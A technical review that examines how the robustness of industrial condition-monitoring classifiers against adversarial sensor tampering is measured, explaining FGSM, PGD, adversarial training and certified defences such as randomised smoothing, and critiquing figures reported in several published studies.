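# Evaluating the robustness of industrial condition monitoring classifiers: what the misclassification rate under attack should measure

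## Condition monitoring classifiers, adversarial inputs and the basic figures

Condition monitoring uses sensors to track a machine or process plant so that staff notice a fault before it does damage. A condition monitoring classifier is a model, often a neural network, that uses the sensor data to assign a state, either normal or a named fault. An intruder who alters the data before it reaches the model can make it assign the wrong state. Researchers test classifiers against such tampering and usually report the percentage of right or wrong labels, but they disagree on what that percentage should measure.

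In *Generation of Adversarial Examples to Prevent Misclassification*, Specht, Otto and colleagues (2018) attacked a neural network that monitored production data and then retrained it on the altered inputs, a method they named CyberProtect. They report that retraining raised the classification rate from 20% to 82%. Retraining may have fixed the weakness, but these two figures alone are not enough to tell. Interpreting them requires knowing what goes into such a classifier, how an attack works and which figures describe the outcome.

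### From sensor to maintenance decision

In a ball bearing, the balls roll between an inner and an outer ring, whose running surfaces engineers call races or raceways. When a pit forms in a race, each passing ball strikes it and the housing shakes. An accelerometer on the housing records the shaking as a stream of numbers, which software cuts into short stretches called windows. For each window, the classifier takes in either the raw readings or a few numbers computed from them, called features, and assigns a state such as normal, ball fault, inner-race fault or outer-race fault. If the label is a fault, a planner orders a bearing and books a stop; otherwise the machine keeps running.

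Case Western Reserve University's *Bearing Data Center* provides public recordings of this kind, known as the CWRU bearing data. The university's engineers ran a 2 horsepower electric motor with healthy bearings and then with bearings they had deliberately pitted by electro-discharge machining, which removes metal with sparks. The pits were 0.007 to 0.040 inches across and sat on the inner race, the outer race or a ball, and the motor ran under loads of 0 to 3 horsepower. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Apparatus & Procedures*, the accelerometers sat on magnetic bases and the recorder took 12,000 samples per second, or 48,000 for some of the faults. At the lower rate, a 0.1 second window holds 1,200 readings. Case Western Reserve University's *Normal Baseline Data* lists 1,797 revolutions per minute for the unloaded motor, so the shaft turns about three times in that window.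 The bearing's condition is known for every recording, which makes the data convenient for research, but they have flaws as test data that a later section discusses.

Unlike a bearing, a chemical plant has many slow signals that depend on one another. The standard test case is the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated plant. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a survey, describes its two simultaneous reactions, which give off heat and yield two liquid products, and the safety limits on the reactor's pressure and temperature. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues, 2024) used an enlarged version of the data with 28 types of fault, 100 simulated runs of each, and 52 sensor values at each of 2,000 time steps per run. In each run the plant moves smoothly from the normal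 state to the faulty one.

Pozdnyakov and colleagues used a window of 32 time steps, so the classifier receives 32 × 52 = 1,664 numbers. It scores each possible state and assigns the label with the highest score. Then the window slides forward and the classifier labels the plant again. An operator who sees a fault label can throttle a feed, send someone to look at a valve or shut the unit down. The three neural networks they trained labelled between 89% and 91% of unaltered windows correctly.

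### How a small change flips a label

A toy classifier shows how small changes to many values can add up to a different label. Suppose it multiplies each of the 1,664 values in a window by a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, adds up the products and reports a fault when the total is above zero. A window from a faulty plant has a total of 2, a clear fault. An attacker then shifts every value by 0.015 in whichever direction lowers the total. Each shift lowers it by only 0.0015, but all 1,664 together lower it by about 2.5, to about −0.5, and the label changes to normal.

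Random shifts of the same size would do almost nothing, because most of them cancel. They would typically change the total by 0.0015 × √1,664, or about 0.06. The attack works because many tiny changes all push the total in the same direction, so an attacker can move the total further when the window contains more values.

For small changes to its input, a real network behaves much like a simple sum. Pozdnyakov and colleagues tested random shifts and shifts chosen by an attack on the simplest of their networks. They first rescaled every sensor to a standard deviation of 1, so a shift of 0.015 is 1.5% of a sensor's usual variation, which an operator looking at a trend line would hardly notice. Random shifts of this size left 89% of the windows correctly labelled, the same as with no shift. Shifts of the same size in directions chosen by an attack reduced that to 60%.

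Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example. The limit on the alteration is the budget, written ε: the largest change the attack may make to an input, in a stated unit and by a stated measure of distance. Both statements matter. Pozdnyakov and colleagues limit the largest shift of any single value:

‖x − x'‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the original window and x' the altered one. Another common measure is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared shifts. Under that measure, shifting each of 590 sensor values by 0.01 gives a distance of 0.01 × √590, or about 0.24. The attacker could reach the same distance by shifting one sensor value by 0.24 and leaving the other 589 unchanged. An ε of 0.24 can therefore be a mild attack or a severe one depending on the measure, and readers can learn very little from an ε reported without a unit.

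### The attacks and the defence

An attacker needs the loss to choose the direction of each shift. The loss is a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label. Its gradient shows whether raising each input value would increase or decrease the loss, and how steeply. An attack that uses full knowledge of the model, including the gradient, is a white-box attack.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step:

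x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ l(f(x), y))

In this formula f is the classifier, y the correct label, l the loss and ∇ₓ l its gradient with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, so every input value with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly ε. The attacker used this method on the toy classifier.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller stride α:

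x'ᵢ₊₁ = Clip_ε { x'ᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓ l(f(x'ᵢ), y)) }

After each step, PGD recalculates the gradient at the new point. Clipping then moves any value that differs from its original by more than ε back to the edge of the allowed range. With ε = 0.1, for example, clipping keeps a reading of 1.00 between 0.90 and 1.10, however many steps the attack takes. FGSM uses only the gradient at the starting point. Because a real network's gradient changes along the way, PGD can adjust its direction and usually finds more damaging inputs within the same ε, but it takes more computing time.

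In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals but may still be able to feed it inputs and observe the labels. The attacker can use those pairs to train a surrogate, a second model that imitates the first, then run FGSM on the surrogate and send the result to the real classifier. Pozdnyakov and colleagues did this against the same simple network at ε = 0.015 and reduced its accuracy to 65%, compared with 60% under white-box FGSM. At ε = 0.06 the accuracies under the two attacks were nearly the same, at 50% and 51%, so hiding the model's internals gave that classifier very little protection. Grey-box attacks fall between these two kinds, with the attacker knowing part of the system.

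The defence that CyberProtect uses is adversarial training: training on attacked inputs with their correct labels. In the form that Pozdnyakov and colleagues give, the network minimises

L = l(f(x), y) + λ · l(f(x'), y)

so that it pays for mistakes on the clean window and on the attacked one, with λ setting how much the attacked one counts. The defence can cost accuracy on clean data, which a later section takes up.

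### Four figures from 100 windows

Imagine 100 test windows. The classifier labels 90 of them correctly. Then an attack alters all 100, and the labels come out like this:

| | Correct after the attack | Wrong after the attack | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct before the attack | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Wrong before the attack | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered windows that the classifier labels correctly, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test windows that it labels correctly after the attack, here 60%. The misclassification rate under attack is the remaining 40%, which includes the 10 windows that were misclassified before the attack. The attack success rate excludes those 10. It is the share of initially correct windows that the attack causes the classifier to mislabel, here 30 of 90, or 33%.

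The same experiment therefore yields 40% or 33%, depending on which rate is reported, and both are correct. The gap between them grows as the classifier's accuracy before the attack falls. If only 70 windows had been classified correctly before the attack, and the attack had caused 10 of them to be misclassified, the misclassification rate under attack would still be 40%, but the attack success rate would be 14%.

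None of the four figures distinguishes between missed faults (faulty states labelled normal), false alarms (normal states labelled faulty) and cases where one fault is labelled as another.

### What stands behind 20% and 82%

The public records of the 2018 paper carry its abstract and no full text, and the abstract names neither the data nor the budget nor the clean accuracy. Two other works fill part of the gap. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, Specht and his co-authors used SECOM, a dataset from semiconductor manufacturing, and a white-box FGSM attack that disguised abnormal sensor data as normal. Specht and Otto also described CyberProtect again in *Hardening Deep Neural Networks in Condition Monitoring Systems against Adversarial Example Attacks*, a chapter of *Machine Learning for Cyber Physical Systems* (2021), which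 Beyerer, Maier and Niggemann edited. The chapter has the fuller results:

| Network and inputs | Mean classification rate | Standard deviation | Best | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original network, clean inputs | 82% | 7% | 95% | 60% |
| Original network, attacked inputs | 20% | 7% | 43% | 7% |
| Retrained network, attacked inputs | 80% | 9% | 95% | 50% |
| Retrained network, clean inputs | not reported | | | |

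The chapter's abstract gives 82% for the retrained network, but its results section gives 80% and lists 82% as the clean rate of the original network. The difference is small, but it leaves the method's headline figure uncertain by a couple of percentage points.

Specht and Otto scaled the process data to lie between 0 and 1 and ran FGSM with growing steps until the label flipped or the Euclidean distance passed a limit ε. They give no value for that limit, so readers cannot tell whether the attack changed the sensor readings slightly or severely. (The only ε with a value in the chapter, 10⁻⁸, is a setting of the training software.) The limit also affects how far the result generalises, since Pozdnyakov and colleagues found that a network trained on attacks with ε = 0.1 had no protection against attacks with ε = 0.05 or 0.2. CyberProtect makes its adversarial examples against the original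 network, then trains a new network from scratch on clean and altered data together. Specht and Otto do not state whether the final test used new attacks on the new network or reused inputs built against the old one, which would be a much easier test.

SECOM has 1,567 production cycles, each with 590 sensor signals and other variables, and each cycle serves as one example, as a window does in other datasets. The network has four hidden layers, whose sizes imply about 5.2 million weights, enough to memorise all 1,567 examples and an altered copy of each. A test on cycles the network had never seen would show whether it had only memorised its training data, but the chapter does not describe any split of the data into training and test sets.

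Accuracy also does not show which errors occurred. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *SECOM* (2008) page lists 104 failures among the 1,567 cycles. A program that labelled every cycle "normal" would be right in 93% of cases, well above the 82% that the original network achieved on clean inputs, but would catch no failures. An accuracy of 80% over the whole dataset means about 313 errors, three times the number of failures, so a monitor could reach it while missing every failure.

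If the attacker had altered only the failures, the classification rate on the full dataset could have fallen by at most 7 points, but it fell by 62. Either the attack also turned many good cycles into false alarms, or the test set held far more failures than SECOM does. Specht and Otto report one combined rate for false alarms and missed faults, although they name both as goals of an attacker. A false alarm can stop production for needless maintenance and reduce trust in the monitor, while a missed fault can damage products and machines and endanger staff.

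A confusion matrix, a table of true states against assigned ones, would show how many errors of each kind make up that rate, including mix-ups between faults if the classifier names several. If the classifier labels an inner-race fault as an outer-race fault, the mechanic would probably replace the bearing either way, but the error lowers the accuracy as much as a missed fault does.

The empty row in the table is for the retrained network's clean accuracy. The original network labelled 82% of clean inputs correctly and misclassified 80% of inputs under attack, so the attack success rate was at least (82 − 20) / 82, or 76%. The retrained network misclassified 20% under attack, but the same calculation can't be done without its clean accuracy. If it labelled 80% of clean inputs correctly, the attack may not have caused any of the errors. If it labelled 95% correctly, the attack changed at least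 15 of every 95 correct labels, or about 16%. If retraining lowered clean accuracy, the network would also make more errors in normal operation.

Even if Specht and his colleagues had published all of this, people would still disagree about whether 80% was the right thing to measure. Some hold that the figure should be the worst result that any change within the budget can produce, because any milder result depends on the attacker's lack of skill. Others answer that no real intruder knows every weight of the network and can alter 590 signals at once, and would count only attacks that a real intruder could carry out. Many engineers would start with noise, sensor drift and changes of load, which affect every plant even without an intruder. For those responsible for the plant, the share of wrong labels is the wrong measure, because one missed fault that causes an injury matters more than a thousand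 harmless errors.

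## The view that the figure should measure the worst case within a limit

An intruder who wants a classifier to miss a fault has no reason to alter the input at random. Suppose one in a million of the small changes a test allows would turn the label "inner-race fault" into "normal". An engineer who tries 10,000 random changes has about a 1% chance of finding one and will probably conclude that the classifier is stable. An intruder who follows the gradient may find one within a few steps. An average over random changes is therefore little guide to what an intruder can do.

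A worst-case figure would also stay valid for longer. A rate measured with one attack goes out of date when somebody publishes a stronger attack, and a vendor can make a product look good by testing it with a weak one. A proof that no change within a stated limit can alter a label holds for any attack, noise or drift within that limit, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.

The worst-case error at budget ε is the share of test windows for which some allowed change gives a wrong label. For N windows,

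W(ε) = (1/N) · (number of windows xᵢ for which some x' with d(x', xᵢ) ≤ ε has f(x') ≠ yᵢ)

where d is the chosen measure of distance. Leaving the window alone counts as an allowed change, so W(0) is the ordinary error rate on clean data, and W can only rise as ε grows.

The distance between normal and faulty windows limits how large ε can usefully be. If a normal window and a faulty window lie less than 2ε apart, the point halfway between them is within ε of both, so any classifier will mislabel it for at least one of them.

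### Why attacks and certificates bound it from opposite sides

Nobody can check every allowed change. Even if each of the 1,664 values in a chemical-plant window could only go up, go down or stay the same, there would be about 10⁷⁹⁴ combinations, so engineers can only put lower and upper bounds on W(ε).

The misclassification rate under attack is a lower bound on W(ε). Every wrong label an attack produces proves that the window is vulnerable, but a failed attack does not prove that the window is robust. The attack may have missed a damaging input, for instance because of masked gradients.

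A certificate closes in from above. It is a mathematical proof that no change within ε alters the label of one particular window. Certified accuracy is the share of windows that the classifier labels correctly and for which such a proof exists. Some of the other windows may be safe too, since the proofs rely on simplifications that can overstate the danger. For the same model, budget and distance measure,

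misclassification rate under attack ≤ W(ε) ≤ 1 − certified accuracy

If 40% of windows are misclassified under an attack and certificates cover another 35%, W(ε) is between 40% and 65%. The attack failed on the remaining 25% of windows, but no certificate covers them.

### Randomised smoothing step by step

Randomised smoothing produces such proofs for almost any existing classifier. The engineer adds random noise to every value in the window, with standard deviation σ, and runs the classifier on many noisy copies. The smoothed classifier g then assigns the label that comes up most often:

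g(x) = the label c with the highest probability that f(x + δ) = c, where δ ~ N(0, σ²I)

This vote is hard to overturn. Moving the window a short distance moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap and most of the votes stay as they were. The arrangement that favours the intruder most is a flat boundary between the two labels. *Machine Learning Enhanced Laser Spectroscopy for Multi-Species Gas Detection* (2026), which applies smoothing to a classifier of gas-sensor spectra, traces this step to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics. If a share p of the cloud lies on the correct side of a flat boundary, the boundary is σ · Φ⁻¹(p) away from the centre, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The intruder has to move the window that far before the vote is tied. The certified radius, in Euclidean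 distance, is therefore

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

*Quadratic Advantage with Quantum Randomized Smoothing Applied to Time-Series Analysis* (2024) gives the same condition and credits it to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and 990 of 1,000 noisy copies get the label "inner-race fault". Another 1,000 copies might give a different share, so the engineer sets p to a lower bound on the true share rather than to 0.99. At 99.9% confidence, that bound is about 0.976. Φ⁻¹(0.976) is about 1.98, so the radius is 0.5 × 1.98, or about 0.99. If only 800 copies had got that label, the bound would be 0.758 and the radius 0.35.

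In a window of 1,664 values, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1, shifting every value by 0.024 gives a Euclidean distance of 0.024 × √1,664, or about 0.98. The certificate with radius 0.99 therefore covers every attack that shifts no value by more than 0.024. This limit is larger than the 0.015 at which FGSM did so much damage to Pozdnyakov and colleagues' network. But to get the certificate, the classifier has to recognise the fault through noise about twenty times as large as those shifts. A larger σ gives larger radii for the same vote but blurs the signal more, so accuracy on clean data tends to fall. The proof applies only to the smoothed classifier, which here needs 1,000 runs for each window.

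Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe a certificate that takes less computation to produce. An engineer builds the network from layers that limit how fast its scores can change, so that moving the input by a distance r changes each score by at most a constant K times r. If the highest score leads the next by 3 and K is 1, the lead can't disappear until the input has moved by 1.5, because the top score can then have fallen by 1.5 while the other has risen by 1.5. One run of the classifier gives this radius. But the engineer must design the network this way from the start, whereas smoothing works on a finished one.

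Certificates can also be wrong. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (2025) reports that faults in the design and code of earlier certifiers made their guarantees unsound. It offers one remedy, a certifier proved correct by machine.

### Certified results on sensor data

In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) tried to prove that a classifier for a real fault diagnosis task is robust. The classifier uses the spin rate and friction of reaction wheels, the spinning discs that turn a satellite, to detect four types of anomaly at three levels of urgency. For two of the types, software condenses the readings into a histogram and passes it to a neural network with one hidden layer of 10 neurons. The network is small enough that a verification program, Marabou, can always either prove that the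 label stays the same for every histogram within given limits or find one that changes it.

No tool could analyse the software that prepared the network's input. Longuet and colleagues therefore disturbed each correctly labelled series 10 times, recorded the lowest and highest value of every bar in the resulting histograms, and used Marabou to check all histograms within those limits. With noise of 0.5% of the signal's amplitude, for example, Marabou found that the network assigned the next level of urgency to a histogram within the limits for a mild anomaly. Scaling the whole signal by more than 2% strongly reduced the share of series that could be proved robust. The results improved when they checked only whether the network still detected the anomaly, whatever urgency it assigned.

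These shares are close to certified accuracy, but the proof covers only the network, so they are estimates for the system as a whole. Ten disturbed copies may miss a dangerous histogram outside the recorded limits, and the limits also include histograms that no disturbed series would produce. Using 100 copies instead of ten widened the limits by only about 2%, which suggests that the approximation is good.

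Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026), in *Fortifying Time Series*, applied smoothing to anomaly detectors, which label each window normal or anomalous. They object to Euclidean distance for sensor data, because a signal that arrives slightly late can be far from the original by that measure although its shape is the same. They use dynamic time warping (DTW) instead, which lines up the two signals before measuring the distance, in their tests by up to 4 time steps. They first obtain the radius r as above, using the median anomaly score of 1,000 noisy copies, and then convert it into a DTW radius e:

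e = √(M² + r² − V²) − M if r > V, and otherwise e = 0

M is the largest distance between any reading and the highest or lowest reading within 4 steps of it, and V is the square root of the sum of the squares of these distances over the whole window. DTW counts changes that small as zero distance, so the conversion has to reduce the radius to allow for them. With r = 1, V = 0.6 and M = 0.2, the DTW radius is 0.62. With V = 1, it is zero. Raw bearing vibration can swing from peak to trough within a few samples, which makes V large, so it would probably receive few certificates of this kind.

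Liu and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are genuine with the share of anomalies that raise an alarm. A perfect detector scores 1. Their version is lenient, because it counts a whole anomalous stretch as found once the detector flags one point in it. Some results with σ = 0.5:

| Data and detector | F1 without smoothing | F1 with smoothing | Mean certified DTW radius | Windows with a radius above zero |
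| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite telemetry (SMAP), COUTA | 0.794 | 0.961 | 0.037 | 51% |
| Water quality, DeepSVDDTS | 0.512 | 0.513 | 0.189 | 99% |
| Solar activity (SWAN), COUTA | 0.780 | 0.738 | 0.022 | 15% |
| Credit cards, COUTA | 0.192 | 0.003 | 0.232 | 99.9% |

In the credit-card row, which does not concern machines, almost every window was certified, but the detector was useless. A detector that gives every window the same label would be perfectly stable, so the share of certified windows means little unless it counts only correct labels. Liu and colleagues also report a guarantee that takes correctness into account. On the satellite data with σ = 1, the COUTA detector had an F1 score of 0.961 without an attack, and they could guarantee an F1 score of about 0.5 against an intruder who hides anomalies with a DTW budget of 0.2.

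Their results for server data show how far apart the two bounds can be. No window had a certified radius above 0.386 for the smoothed COUTA detector, so at a budget of 1.0 the guaranteed F1 score is zero. The detector scored 0.464 under an attack with that budget, so the true worst case is somewhere between zero and 0.464. Raising the noise level σ from 1 to 2 increased the mean certified radius from 0.121 to 0.456 but lowered the F1 score from 0.673 to 0.315.

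Some of the published maxima are hard to reconcile with the stated settings. Even if all 1,000 noisy copies agree, sampling error at 99.9% confidence limits the radius to about 2.46σ, which is 1.23 for σ = 0.5. The results for DeepSVDDTS include radii of up to 2.35 at that σ. Either those runs used more copies, or some of the certified radii are too large.

Liu and colleagues leave classification to future work. *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (2024) already applies the usual form of smoothing to time-series classifiers, which are closer to fault diagnosis than a two-label detector is.

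### One curve, two readings

Researchers often plot accuracy against the attack budget ε. Readers can use the plot to find the error rate at a given budget, or the budget needed to reach a given error rate. In the FGSM results for Pozdnyakov and colleagues' simplest network, the network misclassifies 40% of windows at a shift of 0.015, and an attacker who wants half of them misclassified needs a shift of about 0.06.

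Both figures can be calculated from sᵢ, the size of the smallest change that makes window i's label wrong. This size is zero if the label is already wrong. W(ε) is the share of windows with sᵢ ≤ ε, and the average of sᵢ is the area under the worst-case accuracy curve.

The two readings can still rank models differently. Suppose model A drops to 70% accuracy at ε = 0.01 and stays there, while model B holds 95% until ε = 0.05 and then drops to 20%. B is more accurate at a budget of 0.03, but A is more accurate at 0.08. Anyone reporting the size of change needed must also decide how to treat windows that the attack never flipped.

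### Three attack studies from 2021

Early work on machines and structures used only attacks, so it could give only lower bounds on the worst case. Chen and Yan (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, trained six neural networks on the CWRU bearing data, which they divided into nine kinds of fault and one normal state. Each class had 1,000 windows of 2,048 readings, and 20% of the data was kept for testing. All six networks labelled more than 99% of the clean test windows correctly. White-box FGSM succeeded on 66% to 97.5% of windows, depending on the network, and PGD on 92% to almost 100%.

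PGD looks much stronger than FGSM, but it also made much larger changes to the signals. Chen and Yan report a "cost", the logarithm of the ratio of the signal's energy to the energy of the change, so a lower cost means a larger change. Converted into amplitudes, the FGSM changes were 11% to 17% as large as the signal, and the PGD changes were 36% to 50% as large. Because the signals were scaled to lie between 0 and 1, part of their energy is probably a constant offset, and the changes would be even larger relative to the vibration alone. The PGD formula keeps the values between 0 and 1 but sets no other limit, so the success rates of nearly 100% don't correspond to any stated ε.

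When the attack had to produce one particular wrong label, FGSM succeeded on 19% of windows against CNN1d, one of the six networks. PGD succeeded on none, although it made larger changes. The zero reflects a failure of the attack, since FGSM's smaller changes had already worked. A reader who saw only the PGD figure would wrongly conclude that the network was immune.

Habibollahi Najaf Abadi (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Condition-Based Maintenance Capabilities*, also used the CWRU data but cut it into 0.1 second windows and described each with 12 features, such as its peak and its average strength. This was a grey-box attack. The hypothetical intruder knew the features and had similar data, but not the model, so he ran FGSM on a surrogate network and passed the altered features to seven other classifiers. All seven had F1 scores of at least 0.95 on clean data. At ε =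 0.05 the scores were:

| Classifier | Clean F1 | F1 at ε = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Small neural network | 1 | 0.95 |
| Decision tree | 1 | 0.91 |
| Random forest | 1 | 0.83 |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis | 0.96 | 0.52 |

Habibollahi Najaf Abadi calls k-nearest neighbours the most robust. That is true against these inputs, but they were built against a neural network surrogate, and k-nearest neighbours draws its boundaries differently. An attack built against those boundaries might do far more damage. At ε = 0.03, the random forest labelled 498 of 658 normal windows as ball faults but only 3 of 3,693 faulty windows as normal, so nearly all its errors were false alarms or confusion between faults.

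Champneys, Green and colleagues (2021), in *On the vulnerability of data-driven structural health monitoring models to adversarial attack*, studied a three-storey model building at Los Alamos National Laboratory. A bumper between two floors simulates damage, and a smaller gap means worse damage. The classifier receives a curve of 1,640 points that describes how the structure responds to vibration at different frequencies, and assigns it to one of 17 states. It correctly classified 98.6% of 500 test examples not used in training.

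Champneys and colleagues trained a second network to transform every input so that damaged structures would look normal to the classifier and undamaged ones would look badly damaged. When the attacker had full access to the classifier, the transformation hid the damage in all but one of the damaged examples (99.58%) and caused false alarms in all the undamaged ones. Because a single transformation had to work for every input, an attack that searched for a separate change for each example could do at least as well with changes of the same size. But Champneys and colleagues set no limit ε on the changes. They penalised large changes during training and then judged by eye whether the altered curves still resembled the originals.

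That judgement mattered when they repeated the attack without access to the classifier's internals. Nearly all the labels were wrong again, but the altered curves now looked more like the attacker's target class than like the originals. If the curve of a damaged structure has turned into that of a sound one, the label "undamaged" is arguably correct.

### When an altered fault becomes normal

Perales Gómez, Fernández Maimó and colleagues (2022) built their method in *A Methodology for Evaluating the Robustness of Anomaly Detectors to Adversarial Attacks* around this problem. In their example, an intruder closes valves to cut off a district's water. The detector's inputs include the valve positions, from 0 (closed) to 1 (open). The intruder could fool the detector by changing those values to 1, but then the valves would be open and the water would flow, so the sabotage would fail even though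 it would be a success by a plain count of changed labels.

Sensor readings are different. If an intruder replaces the vibration of a cracked bearing with a recording of a healthy one, the bearing is still cracked and the missed fault is real. But no classifier that sees only this window could catch the fault, so missing it doesn't show that one model is weaker than another. The Tennessee Eastman data that Perales Gómez and colleagues used include both sensor readings (41) and settings that the control system adjusts (11).

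They trained two detectors to tell normal operation from individual faults. One was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads the time steps in order and carries information forward. The other was a one-dimensional convolutional network (1D-CNN), which slides small filters along the time axis. Each sample held 5 time steps of 52 values, or 260 numbers, scaled by the mean and standard deviation of the training data. On clean test data, the F1 score was 0.976 for the 1D-CNN and 0.929 for the LSTM.

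The white-box attack is a version of the basic iterative method, which repeats small FGSM steps much as PGD does. Perales Gómez and colleagues aimed every step at the label "normal", moved each value by 0.005 per step and allowed up to 100 steps. They did not clip the result. As soon as a sample's label changed to normal, they stopped altering that sample, so that it carried no more change than the attack needed. (Their printed formula adds each step, which would move the sample away from "normal". The attack's success suggests that their code subtracts it.)

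Two other models then judged whether each altered sample was still anomalous. These were a random forest and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees, and they had learned only to separate normal from anomalous samples. If both labelled an altered sample normal, Perales Gómez and colleagues discarded it as harmless. For the n samples that remained, they define empirical robustness as the average size of the change relative to the size of the original sample:

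ER = (1/n) · Σ ‖x'ᵢ − xᵢ‖ / ‖xᵢ‖

Perales Gómez and colleagues report main results of 1.11 for the 1D-CNN and 0.6 for the LSTM. They interpret these as changes of 111% and 60% of the original sample, and recommend the 1D-CNN. The formula defines a mean, but both figures are medians.

### The same experiment with the opposite ranking

Perales Gómez and colleagues also give the number of samples at each stage, from which the percentages follow:

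| | 1D-CNN | LSTM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anomalous samples attacked | 4,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Labelled normal after the attack | 3,007,479 (75%) | 2,652,192 (66%) |
| Discarded as harmless | 462,023 (12%) | 270,110 (7%) |
| Still anomalous according to the judges | 2,545,456 (64%) | 2,382,082 (60%) |
| Median empirical robustness | 1.110 | 0.601 |

The 1D-CNN is almost twice as robust as the LSTM by empirical robustness. However, the attack hid 75% of faults from the 1D-CNN and 66% from the LSTM, and the 1D-CNN remains slightly weaker after the judges have removed the harmless samples. A plant would therefore choose a different detector depending on which figure it used. If the 66% includes faults that the LSTM had already labelled normal before the attack, the LSTM's result under attack would be even better.

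The figures can disagree because empirical robustness averages only over successful attacks. Suppose an attack on model A hides 40 of 100 faults with a relative change of 0.1 and another 50 with a change of 1.0. On model B, it hides the same 40 with the same change and fails on the rest. Model B is at least as hard to fool on every fault, yet A's empirical robustness is (40 × 0.1 + 50 × 1.0) / 90 = 0.6 and B's is 0.1. The 50 faults that the attack hides only on A are left out of B's average, while the large changes needed to hide them raise A's.

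It isn't possible to tell from the published counts how much of the gap between 1.11 and 0.6 comes from this effect. A fairer comparison would keep the failed attacks and treat each as needing a larger change than the attack allowed. The median over all 4,000,000 samples could still be calculated, because the attack hid more than half of all faults for both models.

The 1.11 is also surprisingly high for this attack. A hundred steps of 0.005 can move a value by at most 0.5, or half a standard deviation, so the 75% and 66% are in effect results at a budget of ε = 0.5. If the readings in a sample have a typical size (root mean square) of 1, the relative change can't exceed 0.5. A relative change of 1.11 requires a typical size of 0.45 or less, even if all 100 steps push every value in the same direction, and 0.601 requires 0.83 or less. Scaling makes the mean square of the training data equal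 to 1, so at least half of the 1D-CNN's counted samples would have to be less than half the usual size. That is possible if a few violent faults account for most of the variation and the other samples are small. The distribution of typical sizes across the samples would show whether this is the case.

Dividing by ‖xᵢ‖ can also give very different scores to two faults that need exactly the same shift. After scaling, zero means an average reading, so ‖xᵢ‖ is very small for a sample close to the average, and dividing by it inflates the score. Perales Gómez and colleagues removed extremely large values from their plot to make it readable, and samples close to the average are a likely source of those values.

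As a check, they calculated CLEVER, a score that estimates, but does not prove, a lower bound on the change needed to cause a misclassification. The median score, in Euclidean distance, was 0.046 for the 1D-CNN and 0.023 for the LSTM, which supports their ranking. But a single step of the attack, with all 260 values moving by 0.005, covers a distance of 0.08, more than either median. The attack could move a sample up to 100 times as far as that, so the smallest change that causes a misclassification may be anywhere within a very wide range.

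The judges are the weakest part of the method. The random forest had an F1 score of 0.844 and XGBoost 0.781, both lower than the scores of the detectors they judged. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the detectors name individual faults and the judges only separate normal from anomalous, but the judges clearly make many mistakes on unaltered data. They may also misclassify the same altered samples as the detector, in which case the method discards dangerous inputs as harmless. Perales Gómez and colleagues acknowledge that different judges could produce different robustness figures, and they chose tree-based models partly because these differ so much from neural networks. A follow-up, *AASI* (2023), is about crafting altered samples that remain valid and abnormal in the first place.

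Evaluators could test the judges simply by showing them the original version of every sample the judges discarded. If the judges label an original normal too, the alteration did not make that sample look harmless, and it should have stayed in the count.

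## The view that only attacks a real intruder could mount should count

To run PGD against a plant's classifier, an intruder needs the network's weights, write access to every sensor value in the window, and enough time to compute the change before the window reaches the model. Few intruders have all of that, so engineers who take this view would leave such an attack out of the misclassification rate.

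Proponents of this view start from how plants are built. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating practical adversarial robustness of fault diagnosis systems via spectrogram-aware ensemble method*, describe a typical layout in which sensors on the bearings send their signals to small embedded devices, which pass them on to a server that holds the model. Companies guard the server closely because it controls equipment or stores confidential material, but the embedded devices are easier to break into. An intruder can therefore alter a signal on its way to the server without seeing the model.

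One embedded device also handles only some of the plant's sensors, and their readings have to be consistent with the rest. If an intruder lowers the flow reading for a pipe while the tank it feeds keeps filling, an operator will notice the mismatch or a simple mass balance will reveal it.

There is also a financial argument for this view. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) considers network intrusion detection, where a classifier sorts traffic into harmless and malicious. It argues that defences against gradient attacks are expensive and bring little return if no attacker can obtain the gradients.

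A realistic test can also be harsher. An intruder who controls the embedded device can replace the whole window and has no reason to stay within ε. The worst-case error W(ε) bounds the intruder's success only if something in the plant, such as an operator watching the trend lines, would catch changes larger than ε.

### Four questions about the intruder

A threat model describes the intruder that security engineers are defending against. For a condition monitoring classifier, it must cover what the intruder wants, knows and can reach, and when and for how long he can act. The threat model below is for an invented paper mill with 60 motors. Each motor has one accelerometer, and the server labels one window per motor every ten minutes.

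| Question | Answer for the mill | Consequence for the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Hide a worn bearing until it seizes and stops the line | Count only faulty windows labelled normal |
| Knowledge | Has public bearing data and some recordings from the mill, but not the model | Build the attack on surrogates trained on other data |
| Access | Controls one embedded device with 8 of the 60 accelerometers, and can't see the labels | Alter only those 8 signals, and allow no queries |
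| Timing | Has to keep the fault hidden for a month | Count a success only if the fault stays hidden throughout |

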